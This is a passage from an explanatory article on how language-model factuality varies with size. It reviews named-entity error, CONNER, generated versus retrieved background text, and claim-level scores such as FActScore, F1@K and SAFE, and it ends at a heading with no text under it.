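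Random sampling raised the named-entity error by 12 to 15 points over greedy decoding at every model size. The 530-billion-parameter model made more of these errors with sampling than the 8.3-billion-parameter model did with greedy decoding, so the decoding method mattered more than a 64-fold difference in size. Lee and colleagues explain that one randomly sampled word can make a sentence false, for example if the model draws 1962 instead of 1961 for Barack Obama's birth year.

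With greedy decoding, models get stuck repeating themselves. The repetition measure was 59% for the smallest model and 16% for the largest. Repetitive text contains fewer separate facts to get wrong, which could distort the greedy scores. But repetition does not explain the effect of size, because with sampling it was below 1% at every size and the named-entity error still fell by almost half between the smallest model and the largest.

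Every model made more errors after false openings than after true ones. With sampling, the difference grew from 4 points at 126 million parameters to 7 points at 530 billion. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at detecting a false opening and continuing it with more falsehoods. When an opening falsely said that Michael Jordan was inactive in the 1980s and 90s, the largest model, using greedy decoding, continued, "The Chicago Bulls were inactive in the 1980s and 90s." The named-entity error can miss a falsehood like this because any article on Jordan mentions the Bulls, so the name passes.

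On 200 texts, the named-entity error matched human verdicts about as well as the entailment ratio did. Its correlation was −0.77 with the verdicts of the paper's author and −0.46 with the majority verdict (negative because more errors should mean less truth). But the human checkers had to call a text factual only if they found support for it in Wikipedia. Both they and the program would reject a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, so the comparison could not reveal when the program wrongly marked such statements as errors.

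Changes to training also lowered the error. Lee and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia, which by itself changed almost nothing. They then put the article's title in front of every sentence, so that "he" or "it" had a clear meaning, and had the model learn only from the second half of each sentence, where the facts tend to be. With sampling, its named-entity error fell from 52.4% to 31.6%, slightly below the 33.3% of the unmodified 530-billion-parameter model. Its entailment ratio also rose, but only to 7.6%, compared with 11.8% for the larger model. Since Wikipedia was both the training text and the reference, part of the gain may reflect closer imitation of Wikipedia.

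These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were only pretrained, without the post-training that current models get, and the methods described below have largely replaced both scores.

### Fidelity to a supplied table

In a more recent study, *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025) used automatic scores to fit a curve to the effect of size in models that turn tables and lists of facts into sentences. They report that errors fall as models grow, although the title may suggest the opposite.

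The researchers took 19 models from three families (Pythia, OPT and BLOOM), the largest with 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one on five collections of data, covering subjects such as restaurants and video games. Four automatic measures scored how well each text agreed with its data. Mahapatra and colleagues then compared two curves for the inconsistency that remained at size $x$:

$$\text{exponential: } Ce^{\beta x} + D \qquad\qquad \text{power law: } Ax^{\alpha} + B$$

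Both curves flatten out, but the exponential one flattens much sooner. It usually fitted better, with $\beta$ between −1.8 and −0.6 when size is measured in billions of parameters. Even at the slowest of these rates, a 4-billion-parameter model has lost 91% of the inconsistency that added size can remove. $D$ is the inconsistency that would remain at any size. The paper therefore describes a fast decline up to about 3–4 billion parameters and little change after that.

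The evidence for the exact shape of the curve is limited. Each model family had only five to eight sizes, and for BLOOM neither curve fitted well in many cases. Nobody checked the scores by hand. The main results come from text generated by random sampling. With greedy decoding, or with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable, inconsistency rose with size in some tests on the restaurant and video-game data. Mahapatra and colleagues suspect that these narrow subjects led the larger models to overfit, or that always choosing likely words reinforced errors from the training data.

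Writing from a table is a different skill from recalling facts. If the table wrongly says that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899, a model scores higher by copying that date than by correcting it from memory. The model has to copy its input accurately but doesn't need to have stored any facts, which may be why a few billion parameters were enough. In the Wikipedia test, where the facts had to come from memory, the named-entity error with greedy decoding was still falling between 8.3 billion and 530 billion parameters. The two studies used different models and scores, so the comparison is loose, but the plateau at 3–4 billion parameters doesn't show how large a model needs to be to write background knowledge.

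### What has replaced these scores

Researchers now often use grader models to compare model output with reference texts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of facts that models fail to recall, uses a grader for its main results and reports exact match and F1 in an appendix as a check. *ListQA* (2026) tested a grader on 3,313 items from lists written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model. The grader's verdicts matched people's on 92.8% of the items, a higher rate than a cut-off based on ROUGE achieved. For longer texts, researchers often split the text into separate claims and check each one, and the CONNER scheme of Chen and colleagues compares generated knowledge with outside evidence.

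*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with GPT-4o mini as a grader on 200 answers that people had judged. Both methods identified 96% of the wrong answers. But only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini. The gap would be smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the two methods disagreed.

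Language models used as graders tend to favor long, detailed answers. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, people rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT gave without examples in its prompt, and 47 of those contained unsupported claims. A grader built on InstructGPT itself accepted 30 of the 47, and one built on GPT-4 accepted 9. As a result, the InstructGPT grader rated the model higher without examples than with them, whereas people rated it higher with them.

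A grader can also apply the wrong standard. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) distinguishes an answer that the reference fully supports from one that is factually correct. If the reference is "1889" and the model answers "1889, in time for the World's Fair", the addition is true but not supported by the reference, so a grader that requires full support will mark the whole answer as a hallucination.

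To see how often this matters, the researchers had one person label 900 answers from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). All the automatic methods, including seven grader models, matched the first person's labels substantially less well than the second person did. Methods that required support from the reference erred mostly by marking correct answers as false. When the researchers changed the graders' instructions to ask about factual correctness, agreement with people improved in most cases. A stronger grader did not reliably solve the problem, since the size of the bias also differed between leading models from different companies.

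This kind of error could lower the scores of larger models in particular. A model with more knowledge can add more true details, and a grader that requires support for each one would count the extra details as fabricated.

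## Whether generated knowledge improves the final answer

Generated background text is meant to improve an answer or reply. To test directly whether it does, researchers can give the text to an answering model and count the right answers. Comparing the text with a reference doesn't test this, because a true passage can be useless and a partly false one can contain the fact needed to answer the question. Three studies ran the direct test on text written by models of different sizes, and in all three the larger models' text led to more right answers. In one study, though, the larger models' text was not reliably more accurate.

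### Scoring the text and its effect

That one is the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, whose CONNER scheme scores both the text and its effect on the answer. To design it, they sorted the errors that LLaMA, a language model from Meta, made on 160 questions and conversations. Four of the resulting scores describe the text itself:

- Factuality: does outside evidence support the text?
- Relevance: how well does the text match the question, according to a ranking model trained on hand-labelled Bing searches?
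- Coherence: does the text read smoothly, within sentences and from one to the next?
- Informativeness: how unexpected is the text to a small language model?

Helpfulness measures how much the generated text raises the probability of the right answer, and validity measures whether the final answer is correct.

To calculate factuality, a search program finds Wikipedia passages for each sentence, and an entailment model compares the sentence with each passage:

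$$\text{factuality} = \min_{i}\ \max_{j}\ \mathrm{NLI}(s_i, e_{ij})$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th sentence, $e_{ij}$ is the $j$-th passage found for it, and NLI is the entailment model's estimate that the passage supports the sentence. The maximum scores each sentence by its best evidence. The minimum gives the whole text the score of its least supported sentence, so four well-supported sentences can't make up for a fifth with a wrong date. Unlike the older scores, this one needs no reference text, and a true statement can pass even if its wording is unusual.

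Helpfulness compares the background with irrelevant text:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{L(a \mid q, k)}{\text{average of } L(a \mid q, k^-)}\right), \qquad L = -\log P$$

$P$ is the probability that the answering model assigns to answer $a$ given question $q$ and either the background $k$ or a randomly chosen irrelevant text $k^-$. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10% with the irrelevant text and 50% with the background. The losses are then 2.30 and 0.69, so helpfulness is 1 − 0.69/2.30, or 0.70. Background that does no better than irrelevant text scores zero.

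For validity on questions, an entailment model judges whether the final answer agrees with the reference answer, so "PRC" can match "China".

The scores can be checked against three annotators' ratings of 400 samples. On Natural Questions, the factuality score had a Somers' D of 0.63 to 0.66 with these ratings. Somers' D is the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks the wrong way round, counting only pairs of texts that people rated differently. If the score produces no ties, a value of 0.65 means that about 82% of pairs are ranked correctly and 18% incorrectly. The named-entity error reached 0.29 at best, and entailment models that relied on a reference text reached 0.51. The factuality score may agree with the annotators partly because both checked sentences against Wikipedia.

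### Retrieved text was more accurate but less useful

Chen and colleagues had LLaMA answer 500 questions from Natural Questions using background from four sources. One was DPR, a retrieval program whose training had included Natural Questions. The others were LLaMA itself, FLAN-T5 (a Google model with extra training on some 1,800 tasks), and an OpenAI model that the researchers call ChatGPT, each given a zero-shot prompt.

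| Source of background | Evidence supports it | Evidence contradicts it | Relevance | Helpfulness | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (retrieval) | 97.8% | 0.0% | 0.75 | 0.12 | 36.9% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 94.2% | 1.0% | 0.73 | 0.22 | 42.0% |
| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 2.8% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 43.4% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 58.4% | 13.8% | 0.68 | 0.00 | 32.5% |

Retrieved text was the most accurate, but text from LLaMA and ChatGPT led to more valid answers. The gap between LLaMA and retrieval is not large for 500 questions. Chance would produce such a gap about one time in ten with two separate samples of that size. ChatGPT's lead over retrieval is slightly wider, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the pattern.

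The researchers concluded that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes. In one of their examples, the question was who wrote the song "The Glory of Love". LLaMA's paragraph called the clarinettist Benny Goodman a singer but correctly named Billy Hill as the songwriter, so the final answer was right. FLAN-T5's output named Irving Berlin, and the final answer repeated the mistake. For a question about rain, sleet or snow with a high concentration of acids, DPR returned an accurate passage about ice pellets, and the final answer was wrong ("icy rain").

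These cases show that an error in a side detail can be harmless, but the figures don't support the larger claim about relevance. LLaMA's text scored slightly lower for relevance than the retrieved text, yet led to more valid answers. Within the generated texts, relevance had a Somers' D of −0.02 with validity on Natural Questions, while factuality had 0.15. In a second test on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, the values were 0.09 and 0.24. These associations are all weak, but for generated text, factuality predicted a valid answer better than relevance did.

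Retrieved text showed the opposite pattern on Natural Questions, with 0.19 for relevance and 0.04 for factuality. This is expected when nearly all the text is accurate, because factuality then varies too little to explain why some answers are right and others wrong.

In the conversations, DPR's passages were almost irrelevant, scoring 0.09 for relevance and zero for helpfulness. Yet 61.5% of the replies written with them were valid, compared with 59.8% for ChatGPT's background and 63.5% for LLaMA's. An answering model can evidently ignore a useless passage and still write something true, so a valid reply is weak evidence that the background helped.

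The final answer may depend most on whether the one necessary fact is present, correct and easy to find, and none of CONNER's four text scores measures exactly that. Yu and colleagues illustrate the last condition with the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god. A retrieved passage and one generated by InstructGPT both contained the answer, Olympia. The retrieved passage mentioned it only as the site of a sanctuary where the Greeks held a religious festival, while the generated one stated that Zeus was the city's patron god. On questions where both kinds of text contained the right answer, Yu and colleagues found that an answering model still got more right from the generated text.

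Selecting texts by their scores also had a limited effect. When Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT write five texts per question and kept the one with the best weighted mix of the four text scores, helpfulness rose from 0.15 to 0.21, but the share of valid answers rose by less than one percentage point.

### Larger models in the CONNER test

Chen and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions test with three sizes each of LLaMA and FLAN-T5. For this comparison, they allowed negative helpfulness scores.

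| Writing model | Factuality | Relevance | Helpfulness | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 77.3% | 0.63 | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| LLaMA, 33 billion | 65.6% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 40.2% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 94.2% | 0.73 | 0.22 | 42.0% |
| FLAN-T5, 0.78 billion | 50.6% | 0.73 | −0.16 | 25.2% |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion | 65.7% | 0.66 | −0.16 | 32.4% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 58.4% | 0.69 | −0.15 | 32.5% |

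Larger models did not always write more accurate or relevant text. The mid-sized LLaMA was less accurate than the smallest, and the mid-sized FLAN-T5 was more accurate than the largest. But helpfulness and validity rose with every increase in size in both model families.

The rise is less certain than its regularity suggests. With 500 questions, each validity figure has a standard error of about two points, so neither increase between LLaMA sizes is convincing alone. The two larger FLAN-T5 models are nearly tied. Every size of FLAN-T5 also has negative helpfulness, so its text made the right answer less probable than irrelevant text did, although the larger models did less harm.

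The drop in factuality from the 7-billion to the 33-billion LLaMA is too large to be due to chance. Coherence also fell from 0.81 to 0.73, and informativeness from 0.66 to 0.61. Low informativeness means predictable text, so the 33-billion model may have scored lower because it often repeated itself or drifted off topic in response to this particular prompt. Chen and colleagues described zero-shot prompting as highly unstable, and LLaMA was not trained to follow instructions.

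These results seem to contradict the NVIDIA dialogue study, in which human ratings of correctness rose at every step up to 530 billion parameters. The NVIDIA models covered a much wider range of sizes, with the largest about 4,200 times the size of the smallest, compared with about nine times for LLaMA. That can explain at most part of the difference in results, because correctness in the dialogue study already rose clearly over the first tenfold increase in size.

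The prompts probably matter more. The NVIDIA prompts led models of every size to write the same kind of short factual sentence, while CONNER's models had only an instruction and could write several sentences.

Length matters because CONNER scores a text by its worst sentence. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported by evidence, a five-sentence text passes only 77% of the time. A model that writes more would therefore score lower than one that writes less, even if their sentences were equally accurate. Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA made more errors in longer texts. They also found that few-shot prompts tended to lower factuality, which they attribute to the long examples leading the models to write more.

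The two studies' results therefore conflict less than they appear to. All six CONNER scores improved from the smallest LLaMA model to the largest, as one would expect from the human ratings. The exception is FLAN-T5, whose text was little help at any size.

### Tests with a smaller answering model

The answering model in CONNER was itself a LLaMA and could often have known the answer already. A small answering model depends more on the text it reads, so it gives a clearer view of what that text contributes. Su, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, used an answering model with 357 million parameters and varied the size of the writing model. These are the exact-match scores when the answering model read one text per question:

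| Source of background | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing model, 357 million | 22.9% | 28.5% | 26.2% |
| Writing model, 1.3 billion | 23.1% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Writing model, 530 billion | 26.3% | 36.3% | 31.2% |
| Best-matching stored passage | 25.1% | 32.2% | 28.3% |

WebQuestions is another set of real web queries. The answering model was the same in every row, so the gains come from the generated text alone. The dialogue study could not show this. The gains are modest for the increase in size, since a generating model nearly 1,500 times as large added 7.8 points on TriviaQA.

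Only the largest model generated knowledge that led to better answers than a retrieved passage on all three datasets. The retrieved passage came from a database of training questions paired with Wikipedia passages, so it was often about a different question. Comparing the generated knowledge with passages retrieved from all of Wikipedia would have been a harder test.

Yu and colleagues ran that harder test. They used four sizes of InstructGPT to write ten documents per question and compared these with ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They gave either the documents or the passages to a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer the questions. Scores on TriviaQA and WebQuestions improved with each increase in InstructGPT's size, but again only the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced documents that led to better scores than the retrieved passages. The smaller sizes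 are uncertain because OpenAI hadn't published them. Yu and colleagues put the smallest model at 150 million parameters, while Su and colleagues considered it comparable to a 350-million-parameter model.

Scores improved with each increase in model size, and the largest model was the first to beat retrieval. The researchers call this ability "emergent", meaning that it appears only in large models, but the largest model need not have gained a new ability. A weaker retrieval program would have set a lower score to beat. In the CONNER test, even the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was level with DPR, with 37.5% valid answers against 36.9%.

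The lead over retrieval was also uneven. With their best method of prompting for varied documents, Yu and colleagues obtained these exact-match scores from the 3-billion-parameter answering model:

| Source of ten documents | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, through DPR | 66.3% | 50.8% | 50.1% |
| Google search | 70.1% | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 71.6% | 54.4% | 45.6% |

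Generated text scored only slightly higher than Google and, on Natural Questions, well below DPR. The dates of the questions explain part of that gap. About 16.5% of the questions have answers that change over time, and the reference answers match Wikipedia from 2018. An up-to-date answer can therefore count as wrong, and using a newer copy of Wikipedia lowers a retrieval system's score by 4.4 points.

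Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of their results on Natural Questions. In 29 cases, the question or its reference answer was at fault. Of the 22 genuine errors, eight came from fabrication in the generated documents. One document included the false claim that Will Byers dies in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, and the answering model repeated it.

The researchers estimate that writing ten documents with the 175-billion-parameter model takes about 3,000 times as much computation as one search with DPR. Preparing the 21 million Wikipedia passages for search also takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, and retrieval uses less computation overall after about 2,500 questions.

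### Background text compared with none

Beating retrieved text or irrelevant text doesn't prove that background is worth writing, because the answering model might do just as well without any. In the study with the golf example, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write background for T5, which had 11 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues had one InstructGPT model write the background and answer the question. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had several models recite a passage from memory before answering. Scores rose in each case:

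| Answering model | Test | No background | With background |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion | NumerSense | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | Natural Questions | 20.9% | 28.0% |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | TriviaQA | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| UL2, 20 billion | Natural Questions | 10.2% | 14.2% |
| OPT, 30 billion | Natural Questions | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | Natural Questions | 25.8% | 28.7% |

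In NumerSense, models fill in a missing number in sentences about everyday things, such as how many wings penguins have. The last three models come from different families, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the largest gained no more than the smallest.

Sun and colleagues explain the gain with the example of a student asked for the tenth decimal of π. Textbooks rarely state that the tenth decimal is 5, but they often print the digits in order, so a student who recites 3.1415926535 can read off the answer. Similarly, a model may reproduce a passage like those in its training text more easily than it can state an isolated fact directly.

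Liu and colleagues tested whether any extra text would help as much as generated knowledge. On a development set of NumerSense questions, random sentences from GPT-3 raised the score only from 67.5% to 68.5%, while generated knowledge raised it to 78.0%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, random sentences lowered the score from 39.9% to 21.8%. Because irrelevant text can lower accuracy, it is an easy baseline to beat in CONNER's helpfulness score.

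Generated knowledge helped T5 less when the model was already fine-tuned for the task. On QASC, a set of school science questions, the knowledge added about 10 points to the model without fine-tuning but less than 4 to a fine-tuned version. The model fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA gained almost nothing.

How well generated knowledge compared with retrieved knowledge depended on what was available to retrieve. On NumerSense, the score was 65.1% with sentences from Wikipedia and a database of general facts, and 72.5% with generated knowledge. On another test of everyday knowledge, Google results and generated knowledge were almost level. But when Liu and colleagues supplied the facts used to write QASC's questions, the ordinary T5 scored 76.9% on the development set, against 58.3% with generated knowledge.

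The scoring could exaggerate the benefit. Yu et al., Su et al. and Sun et al. all used exact match, so background text could raise the score merely by leading a model to copy a short phrase instead of writing a full sentence. This is a particular concern for InstructGPT on Natural Questions, given Kamalloo et al.'s findings on its zero-shot answers.

The other weakness is that the comparison used a vote over several answers when the model had generated background, but a single answer when it had none. Su and colleagues had the 530-billion-parameter model write eight texts per question, answer once from each and give the most common answer. On TriviaQA this scored 68.6%, against 55.3% for a single answer without background. Most of the gain came from having eight attempts. With just one generated text, the score was 56.3% in one of the paper's tables and 55.3% in another, the same as with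 no background.

Sun and colleagues likewise took a vote over 20 recitations but let the models answer directly only once. Their test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, has a better control because they also took a vote over 20 attempts at chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. PaLM scored 20.5% when answering directly, 23.7% with reasoning and 26.5% with recitation. For UL2 and OPT, recitation was only about one point ahead of reasoning. Reciting facts therefore seems to add a little beyond the benefit of repeated attempts.

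All these models date from 2023 or earlier, before it became common to train models to reason at length before answering. Current models often recall facts in their reasoning without being prompted, so a separate background step probably improves their answers by less than the gains reported above, and by even less when they can search.

### When generated and retrieved text disagree

Yu and colleagues combined generated text with passages retrieved by DPR and scored an average of 5.7 points higher across three question sets than with the passages alone. But combining them works only if the answering model can tell which text to follow when they conflict.

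*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested that directly. The researchers gave each question one generated text and one retrieved passage of about the same length, in random order. They kept only questions on which one text alone led to the right answer and the other alone led to a wrong one. Each model wrote its own background. These are the shares of right answers on Natural Questions when the models read both texts:

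| Model | Only the generated text is right | Only the retrieved text is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 90.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 70.8% | 21.5% |

Every model strongly favoured the generated text, whether or not it was correct. For the questions in the last column, the retrieved passage alone would have produced the right answer every time, but adding false generated text made about four in five answers wrong. GPT-4 did no better here than the much weaker Llama 2 models.

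Favouring generated text is a reasonable guess on average. When the two texts conflicted on Natural Questions, the one GPT-4 had generated was right 59% of the time. GPT-4 read both texts and answered 61% of these conflicts correctly, only two percentage points better than if it had always followed its own text.

The preference for generated text does not seem to arise only because it agrees with what models remember. On questions selected because GPT-3.5's answer from memory differed from both texts, the model still followed the generated text 68% of the time and the retrieved one 13% of the time. Models also favoured text by other models, though usually less strongly than their own. This stronger preference for their own text could have biased the CONNER comparison towards LLaMA's text, since LLaMA was also the answering model.

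Two other causes had more support. One is that generated texts shared more words with the question than retrieved passages did. On TriviaQA, the average overlap was 0.37 for generated texts and 0.18 for retrieved passages, and the preference for generated text was generally stronger where the difference in similarity was larger. The other is that generated texts are complete, while a retrieved passage has a fixed length and may start or stop in the middle of an explanation.

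To test this second cause, the researchers had models write longer texts and cut them to the length of the retrieved passages. They measured the preference as

$$\text{preference} = \frac{g - r}{g + r}$$

where $g$ and $r$ are the shares of answers that match the generated and the retrieved text. A value of 1 means that the model always follows the generated text, and −1 that it always follows the retrieved one. On Natural Questions where only the retrieved passage was right, cutting the generated text lowered the preference from 0.61 to 0.22 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5. Part of the advantage of generated text in these experiments may therefore come from the way retrieval programs cut up their sources, which better passage boundaries could reduce without any change in the size of the model.

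## Checking long answers claim by claim

A long answer is often only partly true, and scoring methods handle this differently. The CONNER scheme of Chen and colleagues gives a text the score of its worst sentence. A more common method gives partial credit by splitting the answer into single claims, checking each against evidence, and reporting the share that is supported. Larger models usually do better on this measure than smaller ones from the same family. The size of the gap depends on which claims the checker counts and where it looks for evidence.

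### One biography, step by step

The software researcher Martin Monperrus asked 29 models for his own biography and marked the errors from personal knowledge. The text below is made up, but its three errors are ones that Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, found in the models' answers:

> Martin Monperrus is a software researcher born in 1978. He earned his PhD at the University of Rennes 1 in 2008 under Mireille Ducassé. He then worked as a postdoc at TU Darmstadt and won a grant from the European Research Council.

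A typical checker works like this:

1. A language model splits the text into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, so "He earned his PhD" becomes "Martin Monperrus earned his PhD".
3. A search program looks for evidence on each claim, in Wikipedia or on the web.
4. A language model reads the evidence and marks the claim as supported or not.
5. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

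With perfect evidence, the result would be:

| Claim about Monperrus | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Is a software researcher | Supported |
| Was born in 1978 | Not supported (1981) |
| Has a PhD from the University of Rennes 1 | Supported |
| Received the PhD in 2008 | Supported |
| Had Mireille Ducassé as supervisor | Not supported (Jean-Marc Jézéquel) |
| Was a postdoc at TU Darmstadt | Supported |
| Won a European Research Council grant | Not supported (no such grant) |

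Four of the seven claims are supported, so the score is 57%. Scoring whole sentences would give 0%, because each of the three sentences contains an error. The method measures whether a particular source supports each claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. If the search finds nothing about Darmstadt, for example, that true claim counts as unsupported and the score drops to 43%.

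Splitting an answer into claims seems to work well, though the later steps cause more trouble. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors compared 410 machine-generated claims with the 15 answers they came from. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without their context, and three claims were missing.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized the method in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Freelancers corrected a machine-generated list of claims for each biography, and others checked every claim against the English Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. For a tenth of the data, two freelancers checked each claim, and they agreed on 88–96% of claims, depending on the system.

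| System | FActScore | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Declined to answer | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 26.3 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 34.7 |
| Perplexity AI (with search) | 71.5% | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 40.8 |

The FActScore is the share of claims that are supported, excluding cases in which the system declined to answer. Irrelevant claims stay in the total and lower the score, so it mixes correctness with relevance. Perplexity AI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without its irrelevant claims, it would have scored about 85%.

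Claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the start. Scores were also much lower for little-known people, with ChatGPT's falling from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure. Part of that drop may come from gaps in the evidence, since obscure people probably have shorter Wikipedia pages, which leave out more true details.

Min and colleagues automated the checking so that they could test more models. They report that their estimates come within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but this holds only if one picks the better of two checkers for each system. The checker built on ChatGPT was off by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points for the three systems, and the one built on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was off by 1.4, 0.4 and 9.9. These are errors in the average, where a false claim marked as supported cancels out a true one marked as unsupported. The ChatGPT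 checker was more accurate on single claims, but its average was further off for two of the systems because most of its mistakes were false claims marked as supported.

The automatic version then scored 12 models on answers about 500 more people. Larger models scored higher within both Alpaca, a family built on LLaMA (65 billion, 13 billion and 7 billion parameters), and Vicuna (13 billion and 7 billion). The Alpaca result is easier to interpret because all three sizes answered every prompt with about 17 claims, so differences in length or refusals cannot explain the order. The larger Vicuna declined 23% of the prompts and the smaller one 9%, and skipping hard cases may have raised the larger model's score.

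Size was far from the only influence. Among models with 7 billion parameters, Alpaca and Vicuna scored about 40%, MPT-Chat 30% and StableLM 17%.

### Why the supported share isn't enough

A model can get a high share of supported claims by writing very little. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of extra training on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. After one of them, FAITH, the model wrote one-sentence biographies with an average of 0.4 supported claims, but it had the highest supported share of all, 37.4%. Without the extra training, the model scored 35.1% and supplied 12 supported claims per biography.

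The share of supported claims also hides differences in knowledge. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar FActScores, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37.

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their score, F1@K, adds a target number of supported claims, $K$. If an answer makes $T$ claims and evidence supports $S$ of them, then

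$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

and the score is zero if $S$ is zero. Up to the target, this simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, so every supported claim raises the score and every unsupported one lowers it. Beyond the target, further claims matter only through $P$.

Here are two invented answers to the same question:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
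|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 40 |
| Supported claims | 5 | 32 |
| Supported share | 100% | 80% |
| F1@20 | 40% | 89% |
| F1@5 | 100% | 89% |

The short answer has a larger share of supported claims. When the target number of claims, $K$, is 20, the long answer scores much higher despite its eight unsupported claims, but when $K$ is five, the short answer scores higher. Choosing $K$ therefore means assuming how many claims a reader wants, and there is no correct value for it.

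Wei and colleagues applied the score to LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that GPT-4 wrote, as DailyAI reported. Their automatic checker, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), used GPT-3.5-turbo to split each answer into claims, reword them to stand alone, drop the irrelevant ones and check each of the rest with several Google searches. They tested 13 models from four families and found that larger models generally made fewer factual errors, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*.

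The score depends heavily on answer length. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, had the highest share of supported claims of any model, at 92.8%. Its F1@64 was only 73.5%, which implies roughly 39 supported claims per answer, short of the target of 64. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95.0%. With a target of 178 claims, it still led, but its score fell to 66.4%.

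Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, used F1@K with a different checker on 16 models and six kinds of prompt, from biographies to history questions. The average rose with each step up in two families:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 52.2 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Mistral (7B v0.2, Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral 8x22B) | 51.5 | 56.9 | 58.5 |

Size was a poor predictor of score across model families. A Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 48.2, higher than the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna at 43.3. Answer length also had a large effect. Two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 43.5 and 56.0, and Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the first version's shorter answers, which were about 9 sentences long, compared with 16 for the second. Larger models' advantage on F1@K could also come partly from longer answers, although the Alpaca comparison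 shows a gain at equal length.

### Was SAFE better than human annotators?

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with those of human annotators on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76, and they described its performance as superhuman. SAFE also cost about a twentieth as much as the annotators.

If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right on about 93% of the claims and the annotators on at most 79%. Nobody checked that assumption, and the figures would not reflect errors that both made.

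Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, replied that "superhuman" here might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. He compared it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that a fair test needed expert fact-checkers and more detail about the people involved.

SAFE's evaluation used only the FActScore biographies, as Song and colleagues point out, so the human annotators were the freelancers Min and colleagues had hired for $15–25 an hour. They had to check each claim against the English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. If a true claim was missing from Wikipedia but SAFE found support for it elsewhere, a freelancer who followed the instructions perfectly would still have been marked wrong. The comparison therefore reflects the evidence each could use as well as how accurately each judged it.

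A later test, in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), used more careful readers and harder claims. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking whether sources supported some 120 claims about research papers. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the verdicts, and SAFE matched their consensus on 81.8%. The sample is small and covers one field, but the result is evidence against a general claim that SAFE is more reliable than people. The original result supports the narrower claim that a program using Google was more reliable on biographies than freelancers using Wikipedia.

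### Padding the answer with easy claims

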